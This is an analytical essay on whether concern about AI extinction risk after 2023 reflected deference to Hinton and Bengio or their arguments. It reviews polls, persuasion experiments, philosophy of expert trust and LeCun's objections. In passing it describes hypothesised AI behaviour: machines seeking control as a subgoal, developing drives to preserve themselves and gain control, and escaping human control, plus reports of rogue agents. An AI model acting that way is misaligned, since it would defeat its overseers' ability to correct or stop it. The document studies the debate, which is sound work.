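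As in 2023, the possible causes of concern came close together. Shortly before or during the polling, there were reports of rogue AI agents, warnings from current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic, and a call by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development.

### Agreement with the Statement on AI Risk

Most Americans agree with the Statement when they see it. Rethink Priorities estimated in June 2023 that 59 percent of adults agreed and 26 percent disagreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 70 percent of 1,001 voters agreed in a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. The paper also cites a 2024 survey by Harvard's undergraduate association, in which only about 40 percent of 273 students agreed.

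The three groups are too different for these figures to show support rising and then falling. The students are closer to a research career than most voters and probably more familiar with prizes such as the Turing Award, so if prestige alone produced agreement, we would not expect them to agree less than the public. They may have agreed less because they rank AI below nuclear war, or because they are more used to scrutinizing a statement's wording before endorsing it.

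At the other extreme, 93 percent agreed in a survey of 89 people who attended a Harvard talk in March 2026 on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the paper about it. The audience included 23 people who worked in a scientific field outside academia and eight academics, so it had a far higher share of likely scientists than any national poll. But people who choose to attend a talk about extinction are unlikely to be typical of their professions.

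Agreeing with a statement in a poll is easy and does not imply much worry. In Rethink Priorities' June poll, a majority backed the Statement, but a larger majority hardly worried about AI from day to day. The median respondent put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 15 percent, though the most common answer was only about 1 percent. The public's median was three times that of AI researchers, who answered a broader question that autumn. Few people who expected a 15 percent chance of extinction within a lifetime would worry so little, so many of the public's estimates were probably guesses.

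People who disagreed with the Statement gave reasons that had little to do with its signatories' reputations. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 23.4 percent of them rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 8.8 percent thought people would keep AI under control. Many also argued that other threats were more urgent.

### Trust, politics and hidden worry

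Most Americans have little trust in the people who run AI companies. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 3 percent said they trust them a lot, 21 percent some, and 74 percent little or not at all. Yet nearly as many people in the same poll were concerned about human survival. Distrust may even add to fear, since someone who thinks a chief executive is reckless has more reason to fear what the company builds. But these figures do not measure how people regard Hinton and Bengio, who do not run AI companies. To measure deference to them, a pollster would have to ask about academic AI scientists separately.

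Political views now seem to affect concern about AI more than they did in 2023. That year, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By about September 2026, the figures were 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Liberals and conservatives can try the same chatbots and read about the same incidents, so under the capability explanation we would expect both groups to become more worried. Perhaps people took their cue from politicians. The Blaze reports that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence and that President Trump rejected the idea. If so, some of the recent rise comes from deference to politicians rather than to founders of deep learning.

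Using AI doesn't seem to make people gloomier about it either. In the summer of 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 54 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. This may be because optimists use AI more. The question also wasn't about extinction, on which the pattern may be different. In YouGov's poll of late 2024, 49 percent of people who claimed to know a great deal about AI feared that it would end the human race, compared with 36 percent of everyone polled, according to MarketingProfs.

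In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people to guess what share of Americans thought AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years. The average guess was 18 percent and the median 13 percent, but only 9 percent said they thought so themselves. Under the permission explanation, people who keep quiet because they feel alone should underestimate how many others share their worry, but these respondents overestimated it. The researchers mention that people may understate their own fears but report other people's honestly. In that case Hinton could have brought some hidden worry into the open, but the gap is small and people may just be bad at guessing percentages.

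### How scientists might differ from the public

National polls include too few scientists to analyse separately. If one adult in 200 were a working scientist, a poll of 1,100 people would include five or six. Even YouGov's poll of 20,810 would include only about 100, and the margin of error for a group that size is nearly 10 percentage points.

Education is a rough substitute for being a scientist, and the results are mixed. In April 2026, YouGov found that 43 percent of American college graduates and 46 percent of Americans without a degree were concerned about AI ending the human race. But 48 percent of graduates were not very or not at all concerned, compared with 32 percent of non-graduates, who were much more likely to be unsure. More education may therefore make people more likely to dismiss the risk, though a doctorate in physics might strengthen or reverse that tendency.

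Scientists could also have reacted to things most of the public missed, such as Bengio's essay or a conversation with a colleague in computer science, and no national poll would show their reaction.

The polls make one version of the endorsement explanation unlikely, in which headlines about the "Godfather of A.I." frightened people in general, and scientists along with them. Public concern hardly moved between April and June 2023 and was no higher in November. If outside scientists did become much more worried that year, the cause was probably something other than the headlines, such as their greater respect for the two men, a closer look at the arguments or their own experience with the new systems.

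## Experiments on who delivers the warning and what it argues

Public concern barely moved in the weeks after the warnings, but a poll cannot show how people would have reacted if someone less eminent had given the warnings. An experiment can test this by using one text and changing only the *source cue*, which is information about who is speaking. The experimenter randomly assigns each participant a version, so any difference in belief between the groups afterwards comes from the source cue or from chance.

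### The ideal test

An experimenter who wanted to know whether outside scientists defer to Hinton would send a short warning about extinction-level risk to a large number of physicists, biologists and chemists. Some copies would carry Hinton's name, some the name of a competent AI researcher whom few readers know, and some no name. Half the copies in each group would contain only the warning, and half would add the reasoning about digital learning and subgoals. Every reader would then estimate the risk, which allows two comparisons:

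effect of the name = average estimate with Hinton's name − average estimate with the little-known name, for the same text

effect of the reasons = average estimate with the reasons − average estimate without them, under the same name

If the endorsement explanation is right, Hinton's name should raise estimates even when the text gives no reasons, and if the argument explanation is right, the reasons should raise them whoever signs. The design would also show whether the two effects combine, with his name making readers take his reasons more seriously.

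The test needs many scientists, because people's estimates of this risk vary enormously. AI researchers' answers to AI Impacts' general question in 2022 had a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. If outside scientists vary as much, an experimenter who wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of d points, at the usual 5 percent significance level, needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 22² / d²

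people for each version. A difference of 5 points requires about 300 people per version. With only 50 per version, the experimenter could reliably detect only differences of 12 points or more.

The experimenter also can't honestly put Hinton's name on a text he didn't write. A jointly written text would solve this. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a 2024 *Science* paper, has 25 authors, some famous and some not, so an experimenter could show each reader the text with just one author's name.

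The best time to run this experiment was April 2023. Most scientists have probably heard by now that Hinton is worried about AI. Those who deferred to him in 2023 have already raised their estimates of the risk, so seeing his name again would hardly change those estimates, and an experiment run now would understate the effect of his warning.

Nobody appears to have published such a test with Hinton or Bengio as the speaker, on scientists or on anyone else, but researchers have run experiments that share some of its features.

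### When only the name changes

The closest evidence on scientists comes from finance. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, wrote a paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute. Smith had about 54,000 citations on Google Scholar and Inoua had 42. In an experiment reported in *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022), a journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some saw only Inoua's and some saw neither.

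More people accepted when the invitation named Smith, so a famous name may attract different reviewers. The fairest comparison therefore uses 313 reports from reviewers who accepted an invitation without a name and then received one of three versions of the manuscript.

| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |
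| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also rated the paper higher on all six questions about its quality, including whether the information was new and whether the data supported the conclusions. Huber and colleagues think many reviewers assumed a paper by Smith was good. The reviewers could not have been trying to please Smith, because he would never learn who they were.

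These reviewers had the whole manuscript and could have judged it for themselves. A marine biologist reading about neural networks is less able to check the reasoning, so she has more reason to rely on the name, and Hinton's could affect her at least as strongly as Smith's affected the reviewers. But the biologist would have to accept that machines might end humanity, whereas a reviewer can recommend publication without believing anything alarming. Smith was also a laureate in a subject close to the reviewers' own, while Hinton's Turing Award may have meant little to a biologist in 2023.

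Smith's name cut rejections by about 26 percentage points compared with an anonymous manuscript, and by about 43 points compared with Inoua's name. The larger figure may be more relevant to 2023, because scientists who had already come across the arguments about AI had usually seen them under a particular person's name, often a philosopher's. If readers had been discounting the arguments because they came from people with little standing in AI, Hinton and Bengio may have helped partly by removing that reason for doubt.

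Weaker signs of status seem to matter much less. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* reports an experiment in which 4,147 scientists in six fields rated abstracts that differed in the author's country and institution. These details had little effect on the ratings. Readers can infer little about a particular author from a university's name, but a Nobel Prize is a judgement on the person. Scientists may therefore defer mainly to a few stars, such as Hinton and Bengio.

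Among the general public, changing the messenger made almost no difference to how people responded to claims about AI's environmental effects. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 American adults either no text or a short text on the subject. The text was favourable or unfavourable to AI and came from a scientist or a journalist. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The unfavourable text lowered the rating by 28 points when it came from the scientist and by 30 when it came from the journalist. The favourable text raised it by 20 and 21 points, respectively. The messenger clearly affected only one of the many outcomes measured, the preference for a refrigerator with AI in it.

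The result counts against the view that the public believes whatever a scientist says. But the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions had scientific authority. The claims were also about matters such as energy use, on which readers may trust any competent reporter, whereas a forecast that machines will escape human control depends far more on the forecaster's judgement.

Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes an experiment closer to warnings about danger. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each spent 40 seconds looking at a mock post on the social network Weibo about a risk from AI. The post came from one of six sources, among them scientists, governments, AI companies and an AI system. Participants reported how credible they found the post and, separately, how much they feared AI. Measuring the two separately is useful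 because a scientist's name could make a warning more believable without making it more frightening. Zhang compared kinds of source, so the data cannot isolate the effect of one famous person.

### Appeals to authority

An appeal to expert opinion raised people's estimates of AI risk less than any other text AI Impacts tested. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four small polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main one. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven texts, and then estimated the probability again. Even the control text, which argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production, raised estimates more than the appeal to experts did.

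This is weaker evidence against the endorsement explanation than it first appears, because the text named nobody, so participants could not take Hinton's record or his change of mind into account. A reader who commented on the results also pointed out that the text described experts as putting "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction. Before they read anything, participants gave estimates with a median of 11 percent and a mean of 24 percent, so most of them were learning that the experts were less worried than they were.

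A participant who gives the experts' figure a weight w, between 0 and 1, will revise her estimate to

(1 − w) × her own estimate + w × 5%

If participants gave the 5 percent figure a weight of one half, one who began at 11 percent would drop to 8 percent, and one who began at 24 percent to 14.5. Only someone who began below 5 percent would go up. Deference itself could therefore have produced the poor result. A fairer version would leave out the number or give the estimate of a named person who is more worried than the participants.

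The ranking of the texts is also unreliable. With 500 people and eleven texts, only about 45 people read each one. In the main poll, 20 percent of participants raised their estimates, 15 percent lowered them and the rest did not change them. For a typical text, that is about nine people raising their estimates and seven lowering them. Participants' reactions were also hard to interpret. One person rated an argument four out of five for being compelling but cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero. People rated the text about music third most compelling, although it gave no reason to expect a catastrophe.

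The Existential Risk Observatory tested a news article about Hinton in the April 2023 survey that it also used to track public awareness. Each of seven groups of 50 Americans read or watched a different news item, one of which was the Fox News article about Hinton's "not inconceivable" remark. Participants listed likely causes of human extinction before and after, estimated AI's chance of causing it, and rated their concern from 0 to 10. The table's second column gives the share who became more aware of the risk, judging by their lists.

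| News item | Became more aware | Rise in mean estimate, in points | Rise in mean concern | Trusted the outlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* on stopping rogue AI | 52% | about 8 | 1.5 | over 80% |
| CNN, with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 | 1.5 | over 80% |
| CNBC, with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 | 1.3 | over 80% |
| *Time*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 | over 80% |
| *Time*, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | – | about 4 | 1.3 | over 80% |
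| Fox News article on Hinton | about 30% | about 4 | 0.9 | 55% |
| Fox News video on the White House's response | about 30% | about 8 | 0.7 | 62% |

The Fox News article on Hinton was among the weakest items on every measure. The outlet probably accounts for some of that, because its other item, a video, also did poorly on awareness and concern, and fewer participants trusted Fox than trusted the other outlets. Hinton's presence did not clearly make up for this. The article raised concern slightly more than the video did, but it raised estimates only about half as much.

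The items also made different claims. Hinton said extinction was "not inconceivable," so a reader who deferred to him exactly would conclude only that it was possible. Yudkowsky, who has argued for years that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, told readers of *Time* to shut AI development down altogether. The groups were also small, which adds to the uncertainty. The gap in awareness between the CNN and Hinton items is about 18 points, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 19.

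In an earlier round of the experiment, in December 2022, a CNN video about the physicist Stephen Hawking's warnings raised awareness much more than the later CNN video with Russell. Only Russell is an AI specialist, so fame may impress the public more than relevant expertise. But the videos differed in content, and different people watched them, the second group after ChatGPT had been in the news for months. The researchers also didn't give a comparable group an unrelated item to read. Participants who had just read about AI were bound to have it in mind when they were asked about extinction again.

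### When the argument changes

If arguments caused the rise in concern, reading a good argument should noticeably change people's estimates of the risk. In AI Impacts' main poll, the average estimate rose by only about 1.3 percentage points after people read one of the ten arguments for risk. Arguments about familiar human processes getting out of hand, such as misuse of powerful tools or events moving too fast, generally raised estimates more than arguments about machines as a new kind of agent. Hinton's account of a system that seeks control belongs to the less persuasive group, although the small samples make that ranking doubtful.

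Readers with technical training did not measurably change their minds either. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academic researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements, for example that catastrophic risks from AI are "generally overstated". Each person then read one of four randomly assigned passages and rated the statements again.

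Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, wrote one passage summarising the fear that machines will pursue goals people did not intend. Another came from a long-standing warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and another from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which tells a vivid story about the near future. The control was a *Wired* article about preventing malicious use of AI, which did not mention human-level machines or extinction.

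Participants found Russell's passage the most plausible and convincing, but no passage changed their beliefs by more than chance could explain. Field observes that passages from experts were generally better received. But he did not test Russell's passage under another name, so participants may have preferred it for its writing, its argument or its author. One participant complained that a passage extrapolated "naively from a graph", an objection that would apply whoever had written it.

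The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Only 87 participants got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. Before the reading, answers to the statement about overstated risks had a standard deviation of 1.19 on a five-point scale. If one simply compares the final answers of two groups, the margin of error is

1.96 × 1.19 × √(2/22), or about 0.7 points

which would hide a fairly large difference in opinion. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading gives more precision, but how much depends on how consistently people answer.

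Field found a clearer pattern when he compared participants by how well they knew the term "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the idea behind Hinton's point that control helps with almost any task. The better they knew it, the less they thought catastrophic risks were overstated. Sixty-three percent had never heard the term or had only heard of it, and 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it, which does not match his results.)

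People who knew the term "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, were also less likely to agree that one can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Of those who knew the term well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field thinks these results suggest that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it. If he is right, many people were unworried in early 2023 because nobody had shown them the arguments, and any speaker who could get them to listen would have made a difference.

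Worry may equally have led people to learn the terms. About one participant in ten was an AI safety researcher, most of them from a single fellowship programme, and such people know the vocabulary and have chosen their careers because of the danger. Knowing the term "instrumental convergence" was also only weakly linked to worry. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers about whether the risks are overstated. Half of the participants agreed that advanced AI would develop drives to preserve itself and gain control, so some must have known or accepted the idea without knowing its name.

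If unfamiliarity with the argument were the main obstacle, a clear passage by Russell might have had more effect. Five minutes is very little time, but even reading Russell's whole book in 2019 did not change what Bengio worked on. People may need other evidence, such as a surprisingly capable chatbot, as well as an argument before they change their plans. None of these experiments combined a text with a demonstration of a new system, so they cannot show whether the two together have more effect than either alone.

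Researchers at the University of Zurich gave more than 10,000 people different accounts of AI's dangers. According to Neuroscience News, the accounts of future catastrophe made people more concerned without reducing their worry about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which still mattered more to them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least mobilising theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the most mobilising. Extinction may therefore be a poor subject for a campaign, but people can believe in a danger and still prefer to march about something that affects them more directly.

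### Talks and debates

A live event also raised people's estimates, although the speaker was not a founder of deep learning. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He spoke at Harvard in March 2026 for about 13 minutes, to an audience already far more worried than the public. The physicist Greg Kestin then challenged him with questions and objections for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

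Kestin and Soares asked the audience beforehand and afterwards to estimate the probability that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment if companies went on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose answers they could match, the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 kept the same estimate. The change depended heavily on how much people said they already knew about the arguments.

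| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The pattern fits the explanation that the arguments persuaded people, since newcomers had heard the fewest of them before. It fits deference almost as well, because newcomers were also the least able to find fault with what Soares told them. The result for experts rests on two people who lowered their estimates. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, when people shaken by the talk might have underrated how much they knew beforehand, which would exaggerate the pattern.

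Newcomers' confidence in their estimates rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, more than anyone else's. The paper treats this increase as a sign that people had really changed their beliefs. It could also reflect a wish to give the expected answer, although the survey was anonymous. No comparison group attended a different talk, Soares was studying the effect of his own speech, and 40 people who answered beforehand did not answer afterwards. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early, the estimates of those who stayed would overstate the talk's effect on the whole audience.

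With those reservations, the event suggests that a person need not have founded the field to raise people's estimates of the risk. It does not show whether Hinton would have raised them further with the same words. Many in the audience had probably already heard of Hinton's warning, which may have helped Soares persuade them. The 25 people with university affiliations did not react significantly differently from the others, but only eight of them were academics, and the rest were students or staff.

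Soares also had time to answer objections, which may matter a great deal. In AI Impacts' first small poll, each argument for risk was followed by counterarguments, with no reply to them. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates and only seven raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on balance. Scientists who read Hinton's warning in 2023 could therefore have formed opposite impressions of his argument depending on whether they read LeCun's objections alongside it.

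At a debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, three weeks after the Statement on AI Risk, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, while LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. The audience voted before and after. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a 3 percent swing to LeCun and Mitchell, although most of the audience still thought AI was a threat.

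Each side had a Turing Award winner, so listeners who trusted founders of the field had to choose on some other basis. One would expect a small swing if the two men's prestige roughly cancelled out, but also if the arguments did, or if most people had already made up their minds. Munk Debates (2023) wrote that only 3 percent of the audience changed their opinions, but a swing measures net change, so more people may have switched and mostly offset one another. The voting system failed at the end of the evening and people voted later by email, so even the direction of the swing is uncertain.

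The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting tournament run by Ezra Karger and colleagues, allowed far more time for persuasion. Specialists and superforecasters exchanged arguments for months and had incentives to persuade one another. Their estimates hardly converged, and the AI experts' median for extinction from AI ended about eight times as high as the superforecasters'. The superforecasters knew the experts were more worried and had read their reasons at length, so neither deference nor argument changed their estimates much.

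Superforecasters' record of accurate predictions gives them an unusual reason not to defer. Most physicists and biologists have no such record outside their own subjects. Those who are used to trusting their own judgement may behave like superforecasters anyway, while those who have never thought about AI may react more like the newcomers at Harvard. The tournament also ended before ChatGPT came out, so its participants weighed the arguments without having seen the systems that changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds.

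## When it is reasonable to defer to a pioneer

In May 2023 Hinton's words won over a man who had found the arguments about AI risk unconvincing. A friend of his tells the story in *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, and asks whether the man was right to change his views so much because of one expert. The anecdote is weak evidence for the endorsement explanation, since the essay doesn't give the man's profession or say whether Hinton's reasons or his reputation moved him. But it raises a question that surveys and experiments can't answer. They can only show whether people deferred to Hinton and Bengio, not whether deferring was sensible, which it can be.

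### How scientists rely on one another

The philosopher John Hardwig argues in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that deference is often more rational than judging for oneself. He considers a person, B, who has good reasons to believe that another person, A, has good reasons to believe some claim. B may lack A's evidence and may even be unable to understand it, but Hardwig still calls B's belief in the claim rational. If it weren't, he argues, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society learned more, because each person could check a smaller share of what was known.

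Scientists are in B's position much of the time. Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper from 1983 with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. The team then measured 300,000 events to find 47 of the kind it wanted. Many of the authors could not have explained where a given number in the paper came from. A physicist who takes Hinton's word about neural networks is relying on someone else's expertise, as she must all the time in her own research.

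Hardwig says a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence, a condition the warnings of 2023 only partly met. In the physics experiment, members of the team had examined the pictures. Hinton has comparable evidence about how neural networks learn, but nobody has observed how machines much smarter than people behave, so on that point the chain ends in an argument. Hardwig counts a sound argument as evidence too, but a careful physicist may be nearly as able as Hinton to judge whether a machine would seek control as a means to other goals, so she has less reason to defer to him on that question than on how neural networks learn.

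For Hardwig, experts also earn their standing through long, systematic study of the question at hand. Hinton had studied neural networks for half a century but had only recently come to think the existential danger was close. In 2023 there was therefore good reason to defer to him on what networks could do, but Stuart Russell was arguably the better choice on what might go wrong, because he had published a book about it in 2019.

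Hardwig thinks a layperson who can't rank disagreeing experts should suspend judgement or admit that whatever she ends up believing has no rational basis. LeCun's disagreement with Hinton and Bengio put outside scientists in that position, unless they could rank the three men, who had shared a Turing Award.

### Experts outside their own field

Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace, later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers tested the treatment and found that it did not work as he claimed. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) uses Pauling to introduce the problem of experts who judge matters outside their competence.

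Ballantyne thinks this happens most often with what he calls hybridized questions, which take evidence or skills from two or more fields to answer. What caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous is one example, since it involves palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Whether AI poses an extinction-level risk is another. Machine learning researchers know most about what future systems might be able to do, but whether such a system could overcome human opposition also depends on computer security, biology, economics and politics, and nobody is an expert in all of those.

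Experts who answer a hybridized question alone often assume that their skills will transfer to the unfamiliar part. Ballantyne reviews research suggesting that skills transfer well only between similar tasks. In a 1941 experiment, schoolboys practised shooting at an underwater target. When the experimenters changed its depth, boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster than the others. But children in Brazil who did sums correctly while selling snacks in the street couldn't solve similar problems on paper at school. In a third study, historians who specialised in other countries interpreted conflicting documents about a battle in the American Revolution better than high school students did, but worse than specialists in American history.

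Hinton may be in a similar position to the historians of other countries. Reasoning from today's networks to larger ones is close to his expertise. Predicting how companies, armies and governments will treat those networks is much further from it, though he has probably thought about this more than most biologists have.

Ballantyne recommends that experts learn the other field, limit their claims to their own field, or work with people who know the rest. Bengio read up on AI safety, and both men later wrote their *Science* paper with co-authors from several other fields. In the spring of 2023, however, Hinton was speaking mostly for himself. His case still differs from Pauling's, because Pauling contradicted the specialists, who could run trials to prove him wrong. Many specialists in the dangers of AI agree with Hinton, though they can't run a trial to test his claims.

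Ballantyne's argument also applies to outside scientists who make up their own minds. A biologist who reads two articles and then dismisses the danger, or becomes convinced of it, is judging outside her competence. Levy and Varley are more lenient in *Mind the guardrails*. They think outsiders can justify such judgements more often than most philosophers have recognised, provided they have a good sense of whom to defer to and how.

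### LeCun's case against the warnings

LeCun's disagreement with Hinton and Bengio starts with what large language models can become. In December 2025, on The Information Bottleneck podcast's *EP20* (2025), he said that trying to reach superintelligence by giving these models more data and more human correction was "just never going to work". He thinks the hardest problem in AI is reaching the intelligence of a dog, not that of a person. According to NYU's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026), a *New York Times* article the next month reported his warning that the industry was heading for a "dead end".

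By then LeCun had left Meta after 12 years to start AMI Labs, which builds "world models". A world model learns to predict, in simplified form, how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. In a lecture on 1 April 2026, LeCun argued that choosing actions without being able to predict their consequences is a bad method and might be dangerous (Brown University, 2026). A system with a good world model could foresee that an action would hurt someone and choose another.

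LeCun sees some danger in current AI, although *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, a LessWrong post, describes him as the only one of the three "godfathers of AI" not to acknowledge the risks of advanced AI. In a May 2026 podcast interview, he explained why he considers large language models "intrinsically unsafe", according to the episode description of *Ep 86*. But he objects to the idea that such systems will outsmart humanity, and he expects better designs to be safer.

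Hinton and Bengio came to think superhuman machines might be only 5 to 20 years away because of language models, so if Yann LeCun is right about those models, their forecasts lose much of their support. But he could still be wrong about the danger. He is trying to build more capable machines with world models, and Hinton's point that digital copies can pool what they learn would apply to those too. A system that predicts consequences well would also be better at pursuing a badly chosen goal. World models would therefore make AI safer only if engineers also gave the systems the right goals and limits, and Bengio says nobody yet knows how to do that.

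### Choosing between the three men

*Experts* (Goldman 2001) asks how a novice can choose between rival experts without becoming an expert herself. It lists five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

These three have nearly the same credentials. They shared the Turing Award, and in 2025 all three also received the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering, according to an interview by Manyika and LeCun (2026). Hinton also has a Nobel Prize, for work on neural networks in the 1980s. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, since the people who award them are vouching that someone has mastered the methods and facts of a field. No prize committee has vouched for the ability of any of the three to forecast how AI will affect humanity.

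A novice will have trouble judging the arguments directly. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only experts can check it. LeCun's claim that language models will stall is esoteric, and so is Hinton's claim that backpropagation may be a better way to learn than the brain's. But a novice can notice who answers whose objections. If one expert rebuts everything the other says and gets no rebuttals in return, Goldman takes that as a sign of greater expertise. He puts much less trust in quick, smooth answers, because practised debaters can give those without knowing more.

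Both sides in this dispute answer objections. LeCun said that machines would have no destructive drives unless people built them in, and Hinton replied that a machine could seek control as a step towards some other goal. LeCun's plan for systems that foresee the results of their actions partly answers Hinton. Bengio's point about goals is a reply to that plan, and LeCun can't fully answer it until he has built such a system and shown that it behaves safely. This slightly favours Hinton and Bengio, though LeCun could fairly say that they haven't built a dangerous machine either.

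Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study which found that 38 percent of nonprofit-sponsored reports on new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. In 2023 LeCun worked for Meta, which stood to lose from strict regulation of AI. He is now executive chairman of a company that will do better if language models turn out to be a dead end. He held similar views in both jobs, so neither employer can fully explain them.

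Hinton had left Google by the time he gave his main warning, and his stake in Cohere, which sells language models, gave him a small financial reason to keep quiet. O'Brien noted that Bengio was the only one of the three who had not taken a job with a tech giant. Both men have since become closely identified with warnings about AI, and Bengio now promotes his own design for safer AI, so by 2026 they had more to lose by changing their minds again. Goldman also warns that a whole research community may exaggerate its findings to attract money, which outsiders can hardly detect. When AI researchers say their technology could end humanity, they are also advertising its power.

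The opinions of other AI researchers don't settle the matter. In 2023, their typical estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5 percent. Someone who thought the fear was groundless would give a much lower number, but 5 percent still implies that catastrophe is unlikely.

Some philosophers doubt that this kind of comparison can work. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) agrees with Goldman that novices have little hope of settling an expert dispute on its merits, but it proposes abandoning the problem instead of judging how reliable the experts are. Here, though, the tests do narrow the problem. A novice who applies them finds no good reason to ignore any of the three men, and is left to judge mainly by the experts' track records.

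### The pioneers' record as forecasters

Goldman thinks past success may be a novice's best evidence of expertise, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can check today. In 2000 only an astronomer could have known whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on a particular day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something other people don't.

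Hinton's bet on neural networks is his most impressive success of this kind. When he started, most AI researchers favoured symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules to symbols. The LessWrong essay quotes him as saying that he was "thinking in biological terms" because his father was a biologist, and that he didn't believe symbolic reasoning was at the core of biological intelligence. He, Bengio and LeCun kept working on neural networks from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, when the field made little progress. The essay credits all three as AI researchers "whose predictions were accurate".

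The essay then gives the three somewhat less credit. They chose neural networks because the networks resembled brains, but the essay argues that the networks probably succeed because of the rich representations they learn. A reader objected that the pioneers had imitated the brain because it was so capable, and that doing so had led them to very capable systems. The reader has a point, since people can have a good reason to expect success without understanding exactly what will produce it.

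A bigger problem is that Goldman's argument relies on repeated success, and this was one bet, which people remember because it succeeded. Many scientists devote their careers to unpopular ideas, and journalists don't seek out the ones whose ideas failed. In any case, LeCun made the same bet as Hinton and Bengio, so it can't help a novice choose between him and them.

Hinton did much worse with a forecast about medicine. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Nearly ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists, many of whom use AI to help them read scans. In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

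That defence is partly reasonable, because software did become good at many image-reading tasks. But Hinton's advice was about a profession, and it depended on things he knew less about, such as what else radiologists do and how quickly hospitals adopt new tools. A forecast of extinction requires a similar step from what a network can do to what will happen in the world, and that is much harder to foresee than hospital staffing.

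Hinton's errors also went in both directions. He expected AI to replace radiologists sooner than it did, but he now thinks his forecast for machines smarter than people was too late, so a listener can't correct his forecasts just by adding or subtracting a few years. According to the LessWrong essay, none of the three pioneers foresaw how fast AI would improve in the years around ChatGPT's release. That counts against LeCun's confidence as much as against Hinton's and Bengio's.

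LeCun has made at least one prediction that anybody will soon be able to check. In the May 2026 interview, he predicted that the AI industry would recognise by early 2027 that it needed a different approach. If companies are still putting most of their money into language models that spring, he will have been wrong about the industry, though not necessarily about the technology. Hinton's and Bengio's forecasts run until about 2043, and if they are right about extinction, nobody will be left to confirm it.

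### What a second warning adds

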